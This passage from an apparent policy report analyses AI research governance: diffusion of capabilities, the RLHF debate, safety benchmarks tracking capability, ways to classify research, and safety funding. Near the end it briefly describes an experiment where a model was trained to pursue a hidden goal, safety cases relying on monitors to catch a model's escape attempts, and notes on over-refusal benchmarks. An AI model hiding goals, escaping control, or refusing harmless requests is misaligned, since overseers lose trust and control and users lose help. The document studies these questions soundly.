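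This suggests that the top companies' staff make most of the useful discoveries, but not all. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many researchers matter. The tens of millions of people with basic skills are an upper limit, since few of them could improve on a leading laboratory's methods. Still, a very small group could make a discovery outside the usual approach. Scher and colleagues note that work on alternatives to today's neural networks might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers.

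### Why the work gets funded and how results spread

Companies have a simple commercial reason to do this research. If a training run costs $300 million, a method that saves 1% of the compute is worth $3 million, enough to pay for twelve clusters of eight H100s. The company can also use the method again on its next model.

More efficient methods also let a company get a better model for the same budget. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2025) that the first developer to reach a new capability may have the market to itself until others can afford to copy it. In uses such as financial trading and litigation, customers gain by having a slightly better system than their opponents, so even a small lead can be valuable. Developers with less money also have reason to look for efficient methods, because they can't outspend the leaders.

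Results spread most visibly through published papers. In 2017 Google's researchers published the dimensions of their network, their training data, their hardware and the formula for adjusting the training, which was most of what another group needed to build its own transformer. Ideas also cross borders quickly. Llama 3 uses a method for tracking the position of words that came from a Chinese company in 2021. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, drew on a method for predicting several tokens at once that company researchers in the United States and France had published eight months earlier.

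Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Two of the transformer's eight inventors did the work at Google but gave non-Google addresses on the paper. A company can more easily stop departing employees from taking its code than from remembering which experiments worked. Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure.

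Results also spread through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Other developers can build on such a model or train their own on its outputs, without paying to train a comparable one from scratch. They don't necessarily learn how the original developer made the model, although many such developers also publish technical reports.

The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI compared them for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found an average lag of four months. It counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader unless the leader was better by a statistically significant margin. The lag was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023.

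The real gap is probably larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The newsletter Interconnects AI adds that the usual tests run models in a simple, standard setup rather than in the coding tools developers train them to use. By all of these figures, open-weight models are at most about a year behind.

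### The case that the leaders keep their advantage

Capabilities research is probably more concentrated than Barnett's study suggests, because the leading companies no longer describe their models as fully as Google described the transformer. Direct measurements of this decline are hard to find, but there are indirect signs. Anthropic and xAI give too little detail for outsiders to count their technical contributors. Epoch AI's data include an estimate of training compute for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI also notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Scher expects that if these companies neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders could learn only what the open-source community knows, which might be several months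 behind the frontier.

A second reason is the cost of finding out which ideas still work at large scale, since many don't. A group with eight H100s might have ten promising ideas and no way of telling which would improve a model a thousand times larger than any it can train. The large experiments that could show this are also easier for a government to detect. But according to Scher, nobody outside the companies knows how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research.

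Even when everyone learns of a new method, the richest developers may gain as much from it as anyone. Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of greater efficiency, which in their model includes both cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level with the same money. By the time a small company catches up with last year's best model, the leader has used the same methods to build a better one.

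A simple calculation shows how long the small company stays behind. Suppose that both developers keep their budgets constant and have equally good methods, that the larger has R times the compute of the smaller, and that efficiency grows by a factor of *a* each year. Then

lag in years = ln R / ln a

If R is 100 and *a* is 3, the smaller developer reaches each level about 4.2 years after the larger one. Faster progress shortens this lag but never removes it. If *a* is 10, the lag is two years.

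Actual followers have caught up faster than the formula predicts. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. With R at 11, the formula gives a lag of about 2.2 years when *a* is 3 and about one year when *a* is 10. Distillation and tuning to the benchmarks, which the formula leaves out, may each explain part of the difference.

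Pilz and colleagues list other conditions that change the result. The leaders' advantage grows if they keep their best methods secret or raise their spending faster than everyone else. It shrinks if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute soon stopped mattering.

The effect on safety depends largely on whether the danger comes from a model reaching a fixed level of capability or from its being ahead of other models. If defenders with better models can stop attackers with worse ones, the performance effect helps, because the leaders can use their advantage to protect everyone else. But if any model above some level is uncontrollable, or lets one person do great harm, a better model elsewhere may be no protection, and the access effect will eventually let many developers reach that level.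 In that case, Pilz and colleagues say, governments may need ways to restrict development, including moratoria on specific areas of research.

### Discovery is diffuse, large-scale use is not

Research into new AI methods mostly lacks the four properties that made ozone-destroying chemicals easy to regulate. Tens of thousands of people at universities and companies in many countries could contribute to it. Until recently, much of the equipment they needed was cheap and easy to hide. As the transformer shows, an official may learn little from reading a research plan. A small saving on one large training run can also pay for many experiments.

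Validating a method on a very large model and then using it to build a leading system is easier to regulate than discovering the method. Few companies can pay for this work, and they need thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. An official can calculate the size of a planned training run in advance, but would still have to examine the code to find out whether it uses a new method. The commercial incentives are as strong as they are for discovery, so a government would have to expect companies to resist the rules and try to evade them.

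A government might therefore tolerate much small-scale research and focus on how the results are used. If it could stop the few companies able to test a promising idea at scale, it wouldn't need to find every group that has one. If Barnett's trend continues, that would help, because discovery itself would require larger and more visible clusters.

The access effect weakens this approach over time. If a dangerous level of capability takes 10,000 H100s today and the compute needed falls threefold each year, a developer could reach that level in the same training time with about 120 H100s after four years and with eight after six and a half. According to Scher, no government could reliably find eight H100s.

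## Telling capabilities research from safety research

A government that wants to restrict capabilities research and support safety research has to decide which projects are which. This is hard because one result can serve both purposes. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably gives the developer more control over the model and also makes it a better product. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. RLHF began as alignment research, and people in the field disagree about whether it did more good than harm.

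### How feedback training works and where it came from

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a program that can mark each answer right or wrong. No program can reliably check whether a reply is tactful or helpful, so RLHF learns from people's choices instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of an AI system playing a video game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which they preferred. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the choices by giving each clip a score. The usual formula, as *B-Pref* (2021) sets it out, is

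probability that people prefer A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is the score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the real choices as well as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the original system to behave in ways that score highly.

Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and could teach it new behaviours with about an hour of a person's time. They presented this as a way for people to oversee advanced systems without spending an impractical amount of time on it.

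Christiano (2023) later explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to favour the ones they rated highly. He expected problems with very capable systems, which might do things people couldn't evaluate. But before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought training on human judgements was too expensive to be practical, so they took little interest in how it might fail. He wanted a working version they could study and improve.

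Christiano's colleagues at OpenAI had applied the method to language models by 2019, and others at the company then built it into products. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may not answer a customer's question. Feedback training makes it behave more like an assistant. One commenter on Christiano's post suggested that the training may matter even more for preventing bad replies, because companies decide whether to launch a chatbot largely by how often it embarrasses them. The Swiss bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch.

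### The dispute over its net effect

Christiano argued that RLHF had so far added little to profits, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also argued that other researchers would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. If nobody had, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly. This last argument is a version of the overhang objection.

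A critic in the comments estimated that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and made it easy to try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how much AI had improved. He accepted the $10 billion as plausible after the critic explained that it was part of a total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion. But he guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed 8 to 16. In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

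The evidence available at the time could not settle how much RLHF contributed. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained to imitate highly rated outputs and a later one trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano saw modest differences between them, though another commenter found ChatGPT much better at conversation than the earlier model. The two models may also have differed in their training data, and because both used human ratings, comparing them can't show how much human feedback as a whole contributed. The critic also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he called it economically unviable. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but this was an outsider's guess, and another commenter replied that Microsoft had just trained it poorly.

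If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the original researchers deserve less credit as well as less blame. If another group would have done the same work a year later, the original researchers sped up AI products by at most a year and gave safety researchers at most a year's head start. Christiano accepts this and says the head start was valuable. He concedes that much of the follow-up work he had hoped for didn't succeed on models as large as GPT-3 and began to work only on later ones. He considers this the most compelling argument against the value of the early work, since safety researchers could have waited.

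*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) is a direct reply from Conjecture, an AI company then working on alignment. It argues that progress grows exponentially, so a small early push has large later effects. But in the simple model of arrival, a one-off gain brings advanced AI forward by the same number of days whether the gain comes early or late. An early push does more harm only if it also raises the rate of growth, for example by attracting investors, as the critic thought ChatGPT had done. Conjecture's stronger argument is that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration because others would cause it anyway, the accelerations would add up.

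Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, objects to much alignment work on broader grounds. He thinks the main danger of superintelligence is that it would give people the power to make terrible weapons, whether or not the system obeys them. On this view, alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. *Position* (2026) warns that governments could use alignment methods for censorship, but opposes stopping the research because badly aligned systems already harm people and would do more harm as they became more autonomous.

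All the estimates of delay are guesses, and nobody has measured the safety benefit of RLHF in a way that allows a comparison. An official in 2017 would have had far less evidence.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

One possible way to separate the two kinds of research more objectively is to use benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The 2024 paper *Safetywashing* examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. Richard Ren and his colleagues first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a general capabilities score.

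They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. They scored every benchmark so that a higher result meant a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
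| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated attacks on its safety rules | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

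For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, so a developer could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model. The negative correlations show that capability can also make a model less safe.

How researchers score a benchmark greatly affects how well it separates safety from capabilities. Two measures of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, show this. The Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy, while the root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score partly rewards correct answers, so an accurate model can score well even if its confidence is poorly judged.

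These correlations describe benchmarks rather than research projects, so a researcher could make a particular model more truthful without making it more capable, even though the two usually rise together across models. *Safetywashing* acknowledges that researchers can avoid confusion by testing a safety method on one fixed model, but says they have often abandoned such habits. It also leaves out interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, because that field had no well-established benchmarks.

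Later studies support the general finding but suggest that the individual numbers are less reliable. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to one another, though the relation to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result companies report for a new model, followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than it followed other bias benchmarks.

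Desai and colleagues also found a clear exception in benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests or harmless ones. These benchmarks measure something that capability benchmarks don't, and models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. But safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed with one another. Their scoring format was a better predictor of which ones would agree than the concept they were supposed to measure. The researchers warn that low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, because it may reflect how varied safety is.

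*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily results change with the choice of measure. It examines R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to decide whether records of AI agents' actions are safe. The average of models' accuracy on safe records and their accuracy on unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge. For safe records alone, the correlation was only 0.16, though it had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested nine models instead of 20. A program that calls every record unsafe would score 0.690 on the benchmark's headline measure, higher than five of the 21 models.

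More capable AI agents may also be less safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary signs, from several benchmarks, that they are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-5 can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. A regulator therefore couldn't assume that a real safety gain would leave a model's capability ranking unchanged, or that a capability gain would raise its safety scores.

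### Five tests a regulator could use

A regulator could classify a project by its purpose, its expected effect, its method, the people who do it, or a measured change in capability.

**Purpose.** *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that a project is AI safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This test would exclude ordinary product development, at least where a company's own plans describe a commercial goal. It would have classed the early work on RLHF as safety research, regardless of its side effects. It is also the easiest test to game, since a researcher need only rewrite a paper's introduction. According to *Safetywashing*, researchers already have reason to describe capabilities work as safety work in grant applications, and companies do something similar for publicity. A legal ban on capabilities research would give them a much stronger reason. Budgets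 and internal messages are harder to fake, but officials would need legal powers to see them.

**Expected effect.** Reviewers could estimate, before the work begins, whether it will help safety more than capabilities. This approach follows the principle of differential technological development most closely, and would catch a sincere safety project with an obvious commercial use. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes a milder form, in which every technical alignment paper would include a brief assessment of whether its technique could help malicious users. But reviewers can't assess effects that nobody foresees. Even after ChatGPT's launch, well-informed people's estimates of its effect on timing differed about fivefold. Applicants would also know the project best and could write the forecast to suit themselves. Conjecture points out that arguments for advancing capabilities have far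 more money and prestige behind them than arguments against, so reviewers would probably hear more arguments in favor.

A rule could classify research by method, restricting new network designs and training algorithms while exempting interpretability and testing. Researchers would know in advance which work was restricted, and an inspector could compare their code with a list. But many methods serve both capabilities and safety research. The same feedback training can teach a model to admit uncertainty or to write more persuasive advertisements. New methods would also appear faster than officials could list them, and a company could describe a new network design as a tool for interpretability.

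The easiest test to apply is who does the work, because an official needs only a list of organisations or teams. A rule covering only companies would have missed the university innovations in Barnett's study. If a rule exempted safety teams, a company could move its capabilities researchers into one.

A regulator could measure a new method's effect on capabilities by requiring researchers to train one model with it and one without it, using the same compute. This would detect a capability gain whatever the researchers called their work. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a related rule, under which a safety fund would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability stayed below a ceiling. Comparing the two models would suit a regulator better than measuring a correlation, because it shows what the project itself changed.

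Even so, the result comes only after the researchers have made the discovery, and small experiments can miss gains that appear at scale, as they would have with the transformer. Developers could also choose tests on which their method shows no gain, or deliberately tune the new model badly. To prevent this, the regulator would have to choose the tests and run at least some of them itself, which takes skilled staff and compute.

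### Four projects

The table applies the tests to four hypothetical projects.

| Project | Purpose | Expected effect | Method | Who does it | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study that suggests a better network design | Safety | Unclear | Safety | Depends on the team | None until someone builds the design |
| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | Safety | Mostly safety | Mostly safety | Depends on the team | None in the model tested |
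| Cheaper training method presented as a safety aid | Safety, as stated | Capabilities | Capabilities | Safety, if a safety team does it | Capabilities, if the test counts cost |
| Narrow medical model | Neither | Little effect on either | May look like capabilities | Depends on the developer | Little, unless the tests cover medicine |

Suppose researchers studying how a model stores facts notice that one part of the network does almost nothing. Their paper helps others understand the model and also suggests a design without that part. Nearly every test would let the study go ahead, and the measured change in capabilities would be zero on the day of publication. The gain would come later, when another group built the new design. A regulator could restrict building the design, but couldn't stop the idea from spreading without controlling the publication of interpretability research in general.

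A dangerous-capability evaluation checks, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts such evaluations as part of the risk assessment that makes up much of safety research. The evaluation itself doesn't improve the model, but evaluators who want to know the worst a model can do may give it better tools or train it further, and those techniques could be useful outside evaluations. In *Expert Survey* (2025), one respondent worried that research on predicting new capabilities could help produce them.

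A careless statistical rule could also misclassify WMDP, the test of weapons knowledge. Its correlation with capability is −87.5%, but the sign is negative only because *Safetywashing* counts a wrong answer as safe. A regulator who used the raw scores would get +87.5% and might conclude that the evaluation was capabilities research.

A company could relabel the cheaper training method as safety research by saying that halving the cost of training would let its safety team build twice as many models to study. That could be true, but the method would also let the company train a more capable model for the same money. Under the purpose test, the method would still count as safety research. A measurement would detect the gain only if it included compute, because the new method might produce a model with the same scores at half the cost. *Safetywashing* describes a real case in which researchers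 increasingly applied the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems that people can't fully evaluate, to work that improved models' performance in mathematics.

The medical model fits neither category. A program that finds tumours in scans isn't meant to reduce harm from AI, and it does little for general-purpose systems. A rule that treated everything outside safety research as capabilities research would restrict the program for no good reason. A rule based on method might do the same, since its developers could use the same training techniques as a frontier developer. A measurement could also mislead if the model worked with text. One of the 12 tests in *Safetywashing*'s capabilities score consists of medical questions, so improving at medicine alone would raise the score a little. The regulator would need to check for gains across many unrelated subjects.

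### Whether the border is clear enough for law

Some writers think no legal definition could separate the two kinds of research. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* says that capability and alignment are "not canonically distinguishable", and gives interpretability as an example. The history of RLHF supports this view, since a sincere alignment project became part of the most successful AI product of its time. So do the benchmark studies, which found that many supposed measures of safety correlate with capability. A vague law could deter honest safety researchers, who might not be able to afford lawyers, while large companies found ways to describe their projects as exempt.

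The opposing view is that a law can work if most cases are clear. A new method for pre-training larger models more cheaply is capabilities research, and a test that catches a model lying is safety research, even if neither label is perfect. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that some safety advances give a company very little competitive advantage, and compares them to the safety information that the rivals Boeing and Airbus share. Other laws also have unclear cases. Tax authorities and courts, for instance, weigh several facts to decide whether someone is an employee or self-employed, because no single fact settles every case.

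The comparison with employment has limits. A tax authority can usually correct a mistake later and collect the money, but a regulator that wrongly approves a capabilities project can't retract what people have learned from the published result. Companies would also design projects to fall on the permitted side, so hard cases would become more common once the law was in force.

How precise the border must be therefore depends on how the government uses it. If officials use it to award grants, a mistake wastes some money or speeds up capabilities a little, and a rough definition based on clear cases is good enough. If they use it to enforce a ban meant to prevent extinction, one mistake could be disastrous, and none of the five tests is reliable enough alone. Officials could combine them, for example by restricting listed methods and exempting a project only after independent measurements showed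 no general gain in capability. That would make relabelling harder, but it would delay some useful safety research and still miss ideas that become important only at a larger scale.

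## What governments and companies can do with safety research

A government needs only a rough definition of safety research to fund it, and safety researchers are willing partners. They apply for grants, offer to test models and often ask for stricter rules, whereas few capabilities researchers would help enforce a ban on their own work. But the field of safety research is small and depends on models that a few companies control.

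### How large the field is

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO defines safety very broadly, so a stricter definition would give a lower share. For 2019 to 2024, ETO found that about 4.5% of the 261,681 AI articles with American authors concerned safety, compared with about 1.5% of the 459,932 with Chinese authors. But Chinese output of safety articles grew faster over those years, by 365% compared with 66% for the United States.

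Safety research rose from 0.3% of accepted papers at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% at the first two conferences of 2026, based on a language model's classification of every paper by its title and abstract. Researchers outside the established safety organisations account for most of the growth. Paper counts may overstate safety's share of all AI research, because leading companies keep many of their capabilities methods secret. But the counts also miss a good deal of safety work that appears only in blog posts and workshop papers.

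By a rough estimate, the equivalent of 600 full-time people worked on technical safety research in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, probably including some of the 600.

Philanthropy pays for much of the safety research outside companies. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). FAR.AI, another research non-profit, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its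 main supporters.

AI companies also employ safety researchers but seldom publish what they spend on them, so there is no reliable total. Some funding is hard to classify even when the amount is public. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports that Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, has raised $8 billion. The company says it will advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. If all of that money counted as safety funding, it would far exceed the grants to Redwood and FAR.AI.

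Much of the philanthropic money depends on how well the AI industry does. Stan estimates the next wave at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two companies going public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that several major donors have a lot of money in AI. One person he consulted replied that safety funding might matter less then. The dependence could also matter in a boom, because a donor with AI shares may find it easier to fund research than to support rules that would slow the industry.

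### Why safety researchers want rules and access

Safety research reduces risk only if developers act on it, which usually takes time. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that this competition makes it harder to put safety first. He called for more coordination between companies and governments, Singh reports.

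Some companies make the same argument. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes OpenAI's complaint that pausing training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did so without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. OpenAI thinks shared standards would remove the disadvantage of being careful. On the company's behalf, Lehane (2026) asks for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Large companies can have other reasons to welcome regulation. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) warns that badly designed rules can keep smaller competitors out of the market.

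David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, thinks new laws alone would not be enough. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blames company culture and wants laboratories to copy the layers of backup protection in nuclear plants and busy airports.

Researchers outside the companies also need more access to models. Anyone can query a commercial model, but reading its internal states requires the weights, and finding out how it learned to deceive may require records of its training. Open-weight models allow more of this work, though they trail the leading closed models by months. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, interface's summary of a paper by more than 30 researchers, says that research infrastructure that gives outsiders access to models without exposing private information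 could make developers easier to oversee.

For now, companies decide what outsiders may see, and even their own staff may not know the limits. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, the company accused them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following procedures. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers reply that they acted within the working norms of the time and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but employees who don't know what is allowed will probably share less with independent experts.

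### Public grants

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has run two grant programmes. Its Systemic Safety Grants, which opened in 2024, offered up to £200,000 each to about 20 projects on making society more resilient to AI failures and misuse. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from governments, charities and companies. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each and for free cloud computing. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the first round of grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. It is too early to judge the results. Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI are among the contributors, so this public programme relies partly on industry funding.

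Canada and Germany have since made a much larger grant to a single organisation, committing 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026 to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes its main project, Scientist AI, as a system that would monitor AI agents and limit what they do. The money will pay for researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada. A large grant lets a non-profit do experiments that otherwise only a company could do, but it also concentrates the risk of failure in one organisation. If Scientist AI works, it will also make AI agents more trustworthy and so easier to sell.

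Even a large grant can't give a researcher access to a closed model or make a developer use the result.

### Requiring companies to spend

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had earlier proposed a more demanding measure in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), which called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. No major AI law has adopted the idea. The European Union's AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier developers, for example, require safety measures and reports but set no minimum for safety spending.

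The closest thing to a trial was OpenAI's voluntary promise in July 2023 to give a new alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received anything close to its promised share. Nobody outside the company could check whether OpenAI had kept its promise, because it had not published how it would measure the 20% or when the team would get it.

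A law could fix the measurement, but companies could still relabel their spending. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on AI research, including $500 million on safety. To raise safety's share to one third without a bigger budget, it would have to move about $2.8 billion from capabilities to safety. It could instead reclassify $2.8 billion of existing work as safety, such as the feedback training that makes its products more helpful, without changing its research. It could also count some capabilities research as an ordinary business cost, which would shrink the total used to calculate the one-third share. Auditors would need a definition of safety research, but ETO found no widely accepted standard and had to create its own definition for its counts.

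Even honest companies might struggle to spend the money well. An extra $2.8 billion would be more than $4 million for each of the 600 technical specialists in the 2025 estimate. Much of it would go to chips or people new to the field, at least at first.

### Protecting outside testers

Legal protection for people who test commercial models for faults costs much less. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies for two promises in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people who test a company's models in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend their accounts, and independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies for it.

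More than 300 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the campaign, but in October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption that would have let researchers bypass technical locks on generative AI models to test them. It concluded that the main obstacles to such testing came from companies' control of their own platforms, which the copyright rule doesn't govern.

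Longpre and colleagues followed up in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes standard forms for reporting faults and a way to send each report to every developer whose models might share the fault. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that outsiders probably need safe harbours to get proper access for studying models in use, and that without them such research is likely to depend on partnerships with the companies.

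A safe harbour has to exclude people who only claim to be researchers, so both proposals depend on reporting rules. It also protects only those who already have some access. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that shows the value of deeper access. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. Four teams are too few to settle much, but a promise not to sue would not have given the fourth team the access it lacked.

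### Safety evidence as a condition for training

A government could go further and require developers to show that training a model is safe before they start. Other dangerous industries use safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer starts with a claim, such as that a model in training can't reach outside computers. They divide it into smaller claims, such as that the test network has no internet connection and that monitors would notice an attempt to escape, and give evidence for each. Reviewers can challenge whichever step looks weakest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for frontier developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

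OpenAI adopted the idea for training in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documents. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration because the complexity of new capability levels makes them harder to write than in aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews and monitors training runs. The company prepares documents on how it trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. A team member who did not write them then writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. A senior research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. Once training starts, it pauses automatically if nobody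 acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. After a serious incident, the company is supposed to publish what it found.

OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. It says these requirements slow its releases. No outsider has confirmed how well the system works, and everyone with a veto is an OpenAI employee. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and ordinary technical staff. He doubts that the full list of measures would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but thinks it would be a great improvement on current practice.

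OpenAI has since proposed a version for the whole industry, in which companies would prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. The levels would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce it. Making this a legal condition rather than a company's promise would require a regulator with its own tests and the power to refuse permission.

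### When requirements become paperwork

Some laws already require tests that researchers don't know how to do properly. Reuel and colleagues compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the state of the research in 2024. They concluded that nobody could yet do the required evaluations comprehensively and reliably, and that for many kinds of risk no evaluation existed. A company can still comply with such a law by running the tests that exist and reporting the scores.

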